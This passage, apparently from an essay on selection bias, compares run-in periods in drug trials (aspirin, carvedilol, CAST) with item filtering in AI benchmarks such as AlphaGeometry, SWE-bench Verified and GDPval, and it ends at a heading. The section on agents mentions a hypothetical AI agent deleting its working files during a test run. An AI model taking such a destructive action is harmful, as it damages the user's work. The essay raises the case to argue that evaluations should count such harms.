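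A later randomised trial, NSABP B-47, tested trastuzumab in women with low HER2 levels. *Current Biological, Pathological and Clinical Landscape of HER2-Low Breast Cancer* reports that disease-free survival was 89.8% with the drug and 89.2% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result showed that the original restriction to women with high HER2 levels had been right.

It was right only for that drug, however. Trastuzumab deruxtecan joins the same antibody to a chemotherapy drug, and it does help women with low HER2 levels. *HER2-Low and HER2-Ultralow Metastatic Breast Cancer and Trastuzumab Deruxtecan* reports a trial in women with low HER2 levels and advanced cancer. In the hormone-receptor-positive group, median survival was 23.9 months with the new drug and 17.5 months with standard chemotherapy. In January 2025, the FDA approved the drug for some advanced cancers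 with even less HER2.

### When to study patients without the marker

The FDA encourages companies to include some marker-negative patients in most main trials that use predictive enrichment. It makes exceptions if earlier studies have shown that these patients do not respond, or if biology makes a response implausible, for instance because their tumours lack the drug's target. The case for including them is stronger if the cutoff between positive and negative is uncertain, or if doctors will be tempted to prescribe the drug to everyone because there are few alternatives. It is also stronger if a large majority of patients are marker-negative. If only 10% of patients have the marker and doctors treat everyone, harm to the other 90% could outweigh the benefit.

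FDA generally does not require such studies for prognostic enrichment, because the relative effect should be similar in low-risk patients and a trial large enough to measure it may be impractical. When companies exclude people to reduce variability, FDA does not ordinarily expect them to study those people either.

Including marker-negative patients need not ruin a trial, because designers can set the size of each group separately and make the marker-positive result the main one. The marker-negative group will usually be too small for a firm answer, but it gives a rough estimate of r. Designers can also use an adaptive trial, which begins with both groups and stops enrolling marker-negative patients if early results show that they respond poorly. Tu and Renfro (2024), in *Latest Developments in “Adaptive Enrichment” Clinical Trial Designs in Oncology*, describe this as a balance between enrolling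 everyone and enrolling only people with the marker.

Companies often exclude marker-negative patients from their trials. Vivot and colleagues examined 35 FDA approvals of cancer drugs whose labels required a marker test. For 24, every supporting trial had enrolled only marker-positive patients. Only six had a randomised trial that included both groups, and in three of those the drug worked significantly better in patients with the marker. The other three results are weak evidence against the markers, because trials designed to detect an overall effect often miss a difference between subgroups.

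Simon doubts that regulators should hold back a drug that works in one group of patients until somebody has tested it in another. That is a good argument for approving the drug, but it does not show that the marker identifies the right patients. Panitumumab, another colorectal cancer drug, targets a receptor called EGFR, so its developers tested it in patients whose tumours had high levels of EGFR. Later research found no link between EGFR levels and benefit. Instead, only patients without KRAS mutations stood to gain from the drug.

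## Run-in periods and randomised withdrawal in drug trials

Researchers often know of no marker that predicts who will benefit from a drug. They can instead use a run-in period, in which they watch how everyone does on a pill for a few weeks before deciding whom to randomise. Collister, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Prerandomization run-in periods in randomized controlled trials of chronic diseases*, found run-ins in 48 of 262 drug trial reports published in four leading medical journals between 2011 and 2016.

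A run-in resembles a trial-run filter, because it selects people by how they did in an earlier attempt. Its effect depends on what everyone takes first and whom the researchers then drop:

| Design | Everyone first takes | Researchers drop | The final comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo run-in | A placebo | People who skip pills, or who improve on the placebo | The effect of starting the drug, in the people who remain |
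| Active run-in | The drug | People who cannot tolerate it, or whom it does not seem to help | The effect of staying on the drug, in people who got through the first weeks |
| Randomised withdrawal | The drug, sometimes for months | People who do not seem to respond | The effect of stopping the drug, in apparent responders |

### Screening out people who skip their pills

A trial compares everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo, so each person who skips pills makes the drug look weaker. Researchers can't drop these people after randomisation, so some try to identify them beforehand. The FDA describes American blood pressure trials from the 1960s in which patients first took placebo tablets containing riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine fluoresce. The researchers randomised only the patients whose urine fluoresced at two visits in a row.

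The Physicians' Health Study, which tested whether aspirin prevents heart attacks in male American doctors, relied on the doctors' own reports. Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea (1998), in *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials*, set it beside a British trial of aspirin in doctors that did not screen this way:

| | American trial | British trial |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded during run-in | 33% | No run-in |
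| Adherence | 90% | 70% |
| Change in heart attacks with aspirin | 44% fewer | 3% fewer |
| 95% confidence interval | 30% to 55% fewer | 27% fewer to 24% more |

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues recalculated the American result as if the trial had randomised everyone who entered the run-in. Let k be the share of people who passed, and suppose that the others would have gone on skipping their pills and got no benefit. The relative risk, RR, is the rate of heart attacks on aspirin divided by the rate on placebo. For the whole group it would be:

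RR(all) = k·RR(kept) + (1 − k)

With k = 0.67 and a relative risk of 0.56 in the doctors who were kept, the relative risk across all the doctors, kept and excluded, is 0.71. The 44% reduction becomes 29%, and the number of doctors who must take aspirin for a year to prevent one heart attack rises from 541 to 807. This calculation uses the dilution formula for markers, with r set to zero. If the excluded doctors had taken half their pills and got half the benefit, the reduction would have been about 36%.

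So the run-in inflated the American result, but neither it nor differences in adherence during the trials can explain most of the gap between 44% and 3%. If the benefit is proportional to the share of pills taken, a fall in adherence from 90% to 70% would reduce the benefit only from 44% to 34%. The British trial was also smaller, with 5,139 participants against 22,071 in the American trial (Mafham, Bowman and colleagues, 2019, *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials*). Chance and other differences between the trials probably account for much of the rest.

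Mafham and colleagues defend run-ins from their experience with ASCEND, a British trial of aspirin and fish oil in people with diabetes. They invited about 400,000 people by post, and about 6% entered a two-month placebo run-in. More than 40% of them were never randomised, mostly because they did not want to continue or did not return their questionnaires. That left 15,480 people, or 4% of those invited. Mafham and colleagues argue that randomising everyone immediately would have caused a "catastrophic" loss of statistical power. They also expect the proportional effect of a treatment to be similar in people who did not take part, even if the absolute benefit differs. That is plausible for differences in age or general health, but it does not hold for differences in pill-taking, because aspirin has no effect on people who do not take it.

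People who fail a run-in also differ from the rest in other ways. *Randomized controlled trials* (Rees, Mott and colleagues, 2016) studied a trial of calcium and vitamin D for preventing bowel polyps. Of 2,573 people who were medically eligible, 314 (12%) failed the run-in, two-thirds of them because they took fewer than 80% of their tablets. Men who had not finished high school had nearly three times the odds of failing. Among women who chose to take calcium, those in poorer physical health failed more often. Under the same written rule, the share of men who failed ranged from 2% at one study centre to 24% at another.

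Doctors have no good way to repeat this selection, because they are poor at predicting which patients will take their pills. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues say this distinguishes a run-in from an ordinary entry rule about age or diagnosis, which a doctor can check before prescribing. They point out that a negative result is more useful than a positive one, because a drug that fails among people who reliably take it is unlikely to do better among people who don't.

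### Screening out people who improve on placebo

In trials of drugs for depression or pain, researchers often use a placebo run-in to remove people who get better without the drug. Some of these people respond to the attention or the expectation of treatment. Others joined the trial when their symptoms happened to be at their worst, and would have improved anyway through regression to the mean.

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues describe a trial that tested whether adding pindolol to the antidepressant fluoxetine helps people with depression. After a week on placebo, the researchers excluded 19 of 132 patients because they had improved, and two more withdrew. In the randomised phase, 75% of patients on both drugs responded, against 59% on fluoxetine and placebo. If the 19 had stayed in, divided evenly between the groups, and responded again, the rates would have been 78% and 65%. The run-in therefore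 lowered the response rate in both groups but widened the difference between them from 13 points to 16. It also moved the p-value from 0.09 to 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues do not object to this run-in, because a doctor who prescribes both drugs can expect a response rate at least as high as the trial reported. But a doctor deciding whether to add pindolol needs to know how much it raises the response rate, and the run-in made that increase look larger.

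### Giving everyone the drug first

An active run-in can hide harm as well as exaggerate benefit. In an American trial of carvedilol, a drug for heart failure, 1,197 eligible patients took the drug before randomisation. Of these, 103 were never randomised, including 67 who had adverse events. Among those 67, 17 had worsening heart failure and seven died. In the randomised phase, 3.2% of patients on carvedilol died, compared with 7.8% on placebo. Carvedilol would still have shown a benefit if all seven earlier deaths had been counted against it.

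The result for side effects was less robust. After randomisation, 5.7% of patients on carvedilol stopped treatment because of adverse reactions, compared with 7.8% on placebo, so the drug looked easier to tolerate than the placebo. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues then added the 60 non-fatal adverse events from the run-in to carvedilol's total, which made the rate 5.1 per 1,000 patient-weeks on the drug and 2.8 on placebo. This is the worst case for carvedilol, since some of these patients would have become ill without it. The run-in had no control group, so nobody can say how many.

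The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that an active run-in can also make a result more useful. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, checked the heart rhythm again, and continued treatment if the drug had worked. CAST copied this practice. All patients first took a drug, and according to the FDA, the researchers randomised only those whose extra beats had fallen by at least 70%. About three-quarters of the first 2,309 patients qualified.

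Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were dangerous. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *final report cast study* (1991). Because of the run-in, doctors could not dismiss the result as a failure to suppress the extra beats. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues conclude that a run-in's value depends on how closely the remaining patients resemble the ones doctors will treat. In CAST the resemblance was close, because doctors were already selecting patients in the same way.

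But patients had also died during CAST's run-in, when everyone was on a drug, so the researchers could not tell whether the drugs were to blame. The follow-up trial, CAST-II, therefore randomised patients during the screening phase too, with some taking a third drug, moricizine, for two weeks and others not. The FDA reports 19 deaths on moricizine and one on placebo. The trial's published abstract reports 17 deaths or cardiac arrests among 665 patients on moricizine and 3 among 660 not taking it. On either count, the drug was killing patients within two weeks, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

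CAST-II also had a long-term phase, in which 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an abnormal heart rhythm. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) gives a p-value of 0.40 for this difference, so it could easily be due to chance. If the first two weeks had been an ordinary run-in with everyone on moricizine, the long-term phase would have been the only randomised evidence, and the drug might have seemed ineffective rather than harmful.

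### Taking the drug away

A randomised withdrawal trial starts with people already taking the drug. The researchers keep those who seem to be responding, then randomly assign them to continue or to switch to a placebo, without telling them which. If more people relapse on the placebo, the drug was helping. Patients spend little time without treatment and can leave the trial as soon as their symptoms return.

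This design can demonstrate an effect with very few patients. Nifedipine became the first drug the FDA approved for vasospastic angina, chest pain caused by spasms in the heart's arteries, after a withdrawal trial of 28 patients. Five of the 15 who switched to placebo had to leave the trial early, while none of the 13 who stayed on nifedipine did. In the terms used for capability scores, such a result supports an existence claim but not a rate claim. The FDA warns that the average effect in unselected patients may be much smaller than in the trial.

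The selection can be severe. According to *Designing and conducting proof-of-concept chronic pain analgesic clinical trials*, withdrawal trials of painkillers exclude people who do not respond, cannot tolerate the drug, improve a certain amount on placebo or do not take their pills.

Stopping a drug is also a different intervention from starting one. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues compare two trials of digoxin for heart failure. In one, the risk of worsening heart failure was 5.9 times as high in patients taken off the drug as in those who stayed on it. In the other, starting patients on digoxin reduced hospital admissions for heart failure by 28% but did not improve survival. The trials measured different outcomes, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a doctor who relied on the withdrawal trial would expect too much from prescribing digoxin to a new patient.

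One reason is that withdrawal itself can make patients worse. *A Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Multicenter Study of Tacrine for Alzheimer's Disease* began with 632 patients, and only the 215 who improved on tacrine in a preliminary phase went on to the main comparison. Patients on tacrine then did better on a test of thinking and memory than patients on placebo, but the placebo group had fallen below its level at the start of the study. Part of the difference may therefore have been a rebound after stopping tacrine.

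Pablos-Méndez and colleagues accept that randomised comparisons after a run-in are valid for the people in them. Leber and Davis (1998), in *Threats to the validity of clinical trials employing enrichment strategies*, do not think this always holds. They examined a multicentre trial in which patients knowingly took the drug before randomisation, and argue that this may have invalidated the later comparison with placebo. That could happen, for instance, if patients had learned how the drug felt and could tell when they were no longer taking it.

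Leber and Davis also doubt that the trial had selected real responders, because the patients' improvement could as easily have been chance. If a drug helps everyone equally and patients' scores differ only by luck, keeping the third who improved most discards two-thirds of the sample without changing the drug's average effect.

Something like this may have happened in another tacrine trial, which Foster, Petersen and colleagues (1996) describe in *An enriched-population, double-blind, placebo-controlled, crossover study of tacrine and lecithin*. In the first phase, which included everyone, patients improved significantly more on the higher dose of tacrine than on placebo. The researchers then repeated the comparison with only the "responders" and found no significant benefit. They concluded that selecting responders had reduced the trial's power.

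### Do run-ins inflate results on average?

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a problem, so those examples do not show how common it is. Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues looked for this problem across 177 trials of drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes (*Effect of a Run-In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects*, 2022). Sixty-six had a run-in. For the main analysis, the researchers matched 32 of these with 76 similar trials that had none.

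The average relative risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event was 0.83 in the trials with a run-in and 0.88 in the others. Within each match, Murphy and colleagues divided the relative risk with a run-in by the relative risk without one, and the average ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.01). A ratio below 1 means that the drugs looked more effective in trials with a run-in, but the interval includes 1, so the difference was not statistically significant. A simpler analysis without matching gave a ratio of 0.94 (0.90 to 0.99). Adjusting for differences such as trial size and patients' age raised the upper end of that interval to 1.

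These results rule out a large average inflation in this kind of trial. The ratio in the recalculated aspirin trial, 0.56/0.71 or 0.79, is far outside the interval, but that trial's run-in excluded a third of the participants. In the trials Murphy and colleagues studied, the median share excluded was 12.3% for placebo run-ins and 13.5% for active ones. If 12.3% of people would have got no benefit, the formula turns a relative risk of 0.83 into 0.85, a ratio of about 0.98. The meta-analysis was too imprecise to distinguish 0.98 from 1, so it is not evidence against the formula.

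Murphy and colleagues think any remaining difference is too small to affect guidelines or prescribing, but that depends on where in the interval the true ratio lies. Trials with a run-in reported a 17% reduction in risk. At a ratio of 1.01, the reduction without a run-in would be 18%. At 0.90, it would be 8%, and the run-in would have doubled the apparent benefit.

The evidence also comes mostly from placebo run-ins. Of the 66 trials, 42 used only a placebo, 14 used only the active drug and nine used both. The meta-analysis found no significant difference in how often side effects made people stop treatment, but a placebo run-in cannot remove people who react badly to a drug they have not yet taken. The finding is therefore weak evidence about active-drug run-ins like carvedilol's. All the drugs were also established treatments for preventing cardiovascular disease, so the results may not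 apply to drugs for pain or depression, for which researchers often use randomised withdrawal.

### What carries over to AI capability scores

In a randomised trial, both groups have come through the same run-in, so if the drug does nothing, they should do equally well apart from chance, however strict the screening was. The exception is when the run-in has compromised the comparison in the way that Leber and Davis describe. Selection can raise a benefit from 29% to 44%, but it does not normally create one.

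Most capability scores have no control group, so the reported score includes whatever selection adds. A reader cannot tell from the translation software's 90% how much is due to easy sentences, though the rival system's 85% on the same sentences suggests that much of it is.

Evaluators can add a control by running an older model, or the same model with its old prompt, on the same items. This is easier than in medicine, where a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. But a control does not make the result apply to the items that were left out. An active run-in works like the filter that kept only the items system A had solved, and so turned a tie with system B into a 36-point win. That win was accurate for the kept items, just as the carvedilol result was accurate for patients who could tolerate the drug.

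The formula for adding excluded people back in also works for test items, with success rates in place of relative risks. But the 2022 meta-analysis is less reassuring for AI tests than for trials. If evaluators drop 12% of items, all of which the system would have failed, a score of 70% becomes 80%. The same exclusion in a trial would turn a 15% reduction in risk into 17%. The proportional inflation is the same, but ten points on a benchmark can change which model looks best. Many AI filters also exclude a much larger share than a typical run-in does. ARCH-B's filter removed more than half of the questions.

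CAST-II has a direct parallel in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. If an agent deletes its working files in a trial run and the evaluators drop that task as broken, they exclude a harm before measurement begins. They should count what happens during screening, and also screen the tasks with a baseline system to separate the agent's mistakes from faults in the task.

Evaluators also have an advantage over trial researchers: they can run the system on the excluded items and measure its success rate on them, provided that someone can grade the answers. In ASCEND, by contrast, many of the people who left before randomisation had stopped answering letters, and Pablos-Méndez and colleagues had to assume how the doctors excluded from the aspirin trial would have fared.

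The main justification for run-ins is weaker in AI evaluation. ASCEND needed to detect a modest difference between two groups, and people who did not take their pills would have obscured it. An evaluator who wants to know whether one prompt beats another has a similar reason to drop items that both prompts always fail. But for a rate claim, the items the system fails are part of what the evaluator is trying to measure.

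## Benchmarks limited to inputs the method or the grader can handle

A run-in removes people from a trial after researchers have watched how they do. Many AI benchmarks exclude items before anyone runs a model, because the system cannot read them, a program cannot grade the answers, or the wording is unclear. These items never appear as failures, and often nobody counts them. AlphaGeometry, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, is a rare case where the developers later published enough figures to calculate the filter's effect.

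### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry proves theorems in plane geometry. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules to derive every fact it can from the premises. If that does not produce a proof, a language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine tries again. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. It solved 25, or 83%.

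The program cannot read English, so people translated each problem into a small formal language. They could use it to state that two lengths are equal or that four points lie on a circle, but not to ask for the size of an angle, describe a moving point or say that one length is the sum of two others. Trinh and colleagues were open about these limits. They took the IMO's geometry problems since 2000, set aside the combinatorial ones, and reported that the language could represent 75% of the rest, which gave them the 30 problems in the benchmark.

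A year later, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reported the original system's results on every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. The 45 problems became 50 after some were split in two. The system's original language could express 33 of the 50 (66%), and the system solved 27. That is 82% of the problems it could be given, almost the same as before, but only 54% of the total. By the inflation identity, the gap is 0.34 × (0.82 − 0) = 0.28, since the system scores zero on problems its language can't express.

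The filter also changed how the program compared with people, who can read all 50 problems:

| | 30 problems in the original test | All 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 (64%) | 27.1 (54%) |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 (76%) | 33.9 (68%) |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 (86%) | 40.9 (82%) |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 (83%) | 27 (54%) |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 30 (100%) | 42 (84%) |

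AlphaGeometry was close to the average gold medallist on the original test but level with the average bronze medallist on the full set. Of the 20 problems outside the original test, gold medallists solved the equivalent of 15 and AlphaGeometry solved two. Trinh and colleagues had warned that the human comparison was only approximate, partly because contestants work from ordinary language. Contestants also earn partial credit while the program gets all or nothing, but this applies to both sets of problems, so it does not explain the drop from gold to bronze.

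Comparisons with other programs were less likely to mislead. Wu's method, an algebraic technique, can in principle settle all 30 problems, so the filter did not exclude it. Trinh and colleagues found that it solved ten within their time limit. Later work raised its total to 15 (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024, *Newclid*), which is still well below AlphaGeometry's.

### What each denominator claims

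AlphaGeometry2 has a richer language that can express 44 of the 50 problems (88%), and it solved 42. At least nine of its 15 additional solutions were to problems the old language could not express, so much of the progress came from expanding the range of problems the program could accept. On the original 30 problems alone, the gain would have been only five.

People still translated the problems. Chervonyi and colleagues also tried automatic translation, in which Google's Gemini model translated each problem five times and then combined the results. It produced a usable version of 33 of the 44 problems. The same system therefore supports three different claims:

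| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| It proves problems that its language can express, once a person has translated them | 42 of 44 (95%) |
| It proves olympiad geometry problems, with a person translating wherever the language allows | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| It proves olympiad geometry problems from their original wording | At most 33 of 50 (66%) |

The last figure is an upper limit, because the program might fail to prove some of the 33. Chervonyi and colleagues reported the 84% in their summary and described full automation as work in progress, which fairly represents the evidence.

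Even the score on all 50 measures performance on olympiad problems, not geometry in general. Sicca and colleagues point out that the first AlphaGeometry could not use Pythagoras's theorem, and they describe it as overfitted to olympiad problems. They also argue that the 30 problems exaggerated the language model's contribution, because it added 23 percentage points to the best version without a language model on those problems but only 6.5 on a second set of 231. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the version without a language model had already solved 92.2% of the 231. That left fewer than eight points to gain, and the language model gained most of them. They also object, with better reason, that nobody has published how the 231 problems were collected.

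### Later results on the same problems

Two newer systems score slightly higher on the 50 problems. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, report 43 for SeedGeometry and 44 for their own InternGeometry, which had up to 256 attempts at each problem. Their problem-by-problem results show that InternGeometry solved exactly the 44 that AlphaGeometry2's language could express. It would score 100% on a benchmark limited to those 44, which would make olympiad geometry look solved. Zhao and colleagues say the other six mostly need calculations that geometry engines of this type cannot express.

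A more general language removes much of that barrier. In 2024, the developers of AlphaProof, another Google system, found it impractical even to state many geometry questions in Lean, so they left pure geometry to AlphaGeometry2 (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). By August 2026, Shen, Guo and colleagues had Lean proofs of 43 past IMO geometry problems, a slightly different set from the 50 (*MechGeo*, 2026). Their system translated all 43 itself and proved 29 of them (67%) without help. For the other 14, it found a counterexample to its own translation, usually because the translation omitted a condition that people take for granted, such as that a parallelogram is not squashed flat. Experts repaired those 14 statements and the system then proved them, which brought its score to 100%.

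Translation can also inflate a score by changing the question. In a wider test of 200 problems, Shen and colleagues' system proved 145 of the translated statements, but three experts had judged 17 of those to be unfaithful to the original problem. Without those 17 proofs, the score falls from 72.5% to 64%. The experts also mistakenly approved 22 translations that the system later disproved.

Researchers don't always use the wider test when one exists. For example, *Euclid-Omni* (2026) still reports its olympiad result on the original 30 problems, with 22 solved.

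### Answers that a program can grade

In most benchmarks, the grader restricts the choice of test items more than the system's input language does. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching, and 40.7% used no other method. Exact matching requires questions with one correct answer that can be written in only one way, which excludes most of what people ask language models to do. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

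The review also recorded how the builders chose their items. Many used more than one method:

| Method | Benchmarks using it at least in part |
|---|---|
| Targeted: defining a range of tasks and picking items from it strategically | 55.2% |
| Criterion: keeping items that meet stated rules | 46.2% |
| Convenience: taking whatever data is readily available | 39.3% |
| Random: defining a range of tasks and drawing from it by chance | 17.1% |

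These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately well. Bean and colleagues recommend more random or stratified sampling, which draws separately from each type of task. That helps only if the builders sample from the full range of tasks the benchmark is meant to measure, because a random sample of questions with exact answers represents only questions of that kind.

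### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether an AI agent can fix real software problems from 12 public Python projects. The agent is given the code and a user's report of a problem, and its fix must pass tests that it never sees. Some of those tests were unfair. One required the fix to display a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read.

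OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 programmers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any of them removed it. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct fix, and the review removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI kept as many of the most time-consuming remaining tasks as possible and drew the rest at random to reach 500. The score of GPT-4o, then a leading model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

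OpenAI argued that the old score was too low because many tasks were impossible. As evidence, it showed that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase could not come only from a shift towards easier ones. But the reviewers had rated difficulty by how long a fix would take if the task had no flaws. They would therefore rate a vague request as a ten-minute task if the fix would take ten minutes once somebody had explained the request. As a result, the comparison doesn't show whether the removed tasks were impossible or required the agent to work out what the user wanted.

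By a rough calculation from the inflation identity, GPT-4o's original score would have been about 0.317 × 33.2%, or 10.5%, if it had failed every task the review removed. Its score was 16%, which implies that it solved around 8% of the removed tasks. Some of those successes may have come from memory, since the fixes were public, but the removed tasks were not all impossible. OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous".

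Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, examined the 500 tasks that were left. They estimated that only 5% to 10% were still faulty, although audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 reopened that question. They were more concerned that the tasks were narrow. About 87% are bug fixes and only 9% are requests for new features. The reviewers expected 91% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and only three tasks to take more than four hours. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

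Besides the review of the 1,699 tasks, another cause was SWE-bench's earlier requirement that each fix come with changes to the project's tests, without which a program could not grade it. Brand and Denain say that this requirement favours small, isolated bugs. They conclude that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a system, work from a vague request or work on a company's private code.

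### Tests of paid work

Benchmarks of paid work make broader claims, so their exclusions matter more. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing website. They excluded work that involves physical labour, a team or contact with the client. They also excluded work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a site's search ranking, and work that graders could not view in a web browser. The final 240 projects cover 23 of the 64 categories.

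Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. That exclusion lowers the score, while leaving out work with clients probably raises it, and nobody has measured the net effect. The researchers call the benchmark highly representative and show that its projects take about as long as those in a sample of real Upwork jobs, but jobs that take equally long can still differ in how much they depend on talking to the client.

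When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for the newer model. These scores are still evidence of rapid progress because the projects stayed the same, but the exclusions mean that 41.3% is not the share of remote work that AI can do.

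OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers longer-term jobs. It includes 44 occupations, chosen as the highest-earning in each of nine large sectors of the US economy, provided that at least 60% of an occupation's tasks were digital. It excludes tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data, specialist commercial software or communication with other people. At launch, experts judged 47.6% of the best model's work to be at least as good as a professional's.

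In 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed no more than 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The grading differed, and the Remote Labor Index projects were longer, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work compared with five for GDPval tasks. The choice of work also matters, because GDPval contains a lot of writing and research, which models were already good at, while the Remote Labor Index contains mostly design, video, audio and engineering.

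Patwardhan and colleagues did test one of their exclusions. GDPval's instructions contain everything the model needs to know, which real workers often have to find out for themselves. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, but its results still use GDPval's original 220 public tasks.

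### Clear-cut cases and unreadable images in medicine

Diagnostic tests in medicine have a similar problem, called spectrum bias. A test looks more accurate when researchers try it on people who are plainly ill or plainly healthy than when they try it on the doubtful cases that doctors need it for. Unlike a trial that enrols only marker-positive patients, a study of only these clear cases usually has no randomised comparison.

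*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* compares two attempts to measure the bias. Both use the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer and colleagues (1999) found that this ratio was three times as high in studies that compared known patients with a separate control group as in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test that detects 80% of cases and correctly gives a negative result for 90% of healthy people has a ratio of 36. Tripling the ratio to 108 could make those rates appear to be 90% and 92%.

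Rutjes and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that the diagnostic odds ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy people. The confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result alone does not establish the bias. According to the radiology review, this ratio can also miss a bias that raises one kind of accuracy and lowers the other.

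The bias does not appear everywhere. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* dropped four studies with clear-cut controls and found similar accuracy in the remaining five, though with wide margins of error. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* reviewed AI that detects a hip disease and found the reverse pattern. The AI detected 89% of cases in studies with healthy controls and 95% in studies whose controls had other diseases. These were different studies of different systems, so the type of control may not explain the difference. Still, evaluators cannot assume that a filter has raised a score by a standard amount.

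Like AlphaGeometry, image-reading AI cannot accept some inputs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. In its first six months in clinics in Thailand, nurses gave it 1,838 images, and it rejected 21% as too poor to grade. If such a system correctly reads about 90% of the images it accepts, it gives a correct reading for only 71% of all the images. Staff can pass the rejected images to a specialist, as with the sentences that the translation software could not parse, but a health service needs to know the rejection rate to decide how many specialists to employ.

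### When it is right to leave an item out

Benchmark builders can reply that a broken item measures nothing, and they are right about the task with the hidden warning message. No programmer could guess the exact wording, so a model's failure is not evidence about its skill. Removing the task makes the score more accurate, because the task was never a real example of the work the benchmark covers.

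This defence holds only if the fault would defeat any solver, however capable. It does not apply to the geometry problems that AlphaGeometry could not take as input, because gold medallists solved about three-quarters of the 20 outside the original set. It applies to vague requests only in some settings. An outsider may be unable to find out what the user meant, but an engineer on the project could ask, and an agent working in a company might be able to as well.

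People can grade some answers that a program cannot. Mazeika and colleagues had people judge videos, floor plans and games, and after training, their graders agreed 94% of the time. The usual obstacle is cost, which is a legitimate reason to leave items out. But unlike a broken test, the cost of grading an item is no reason to think the item is irrelevant to the claim.

Dropping vague tasks to reduce noise is easier to justify for a comparison of two versions of a coding agent than for a claim about how much of an engineer's work the agent can do. Even the comparison could mislead if the new version improved mainly at handling vague requests.

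Most of the tasks removed from SWE-bench seem to meet the stricter standard. Reviewers removed 68.3% of all the tasks. They flagged the tests in 61.1% of all the tasks and removed the remaining 7% or so, about 120 tasks, for other reasons, mainly vague descriptions. OpenAI published the reviewers' ratings for every task, so anyone can run a model on those 120 separately and see how much excluding them matters.

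## Test items chosen by trial runs on models or people

The filters on AlphaGeometry and SWE-bench looked at the items themselves. A trial-run filter looks at the results of an earlier attempt. The direction of the bias depends on who made the attempt and which outcome the builders kept. Compared with scores on all the candidate items, the usual effects are:

| Builders keep | Models or people who did the trial run | Everyone else |
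|---|---|---|
| Items a model solved | Score too high | Too high, but by less |
| Items models failed | Score too low | Too low, but by less, so other models look better beside them |
| Items people solved | Human score too high | Models' scores too high if they find the same items easy |

Benchmark builders mostly keep items that models failed, as with ARCH-B.

### Humanity's Last Exam

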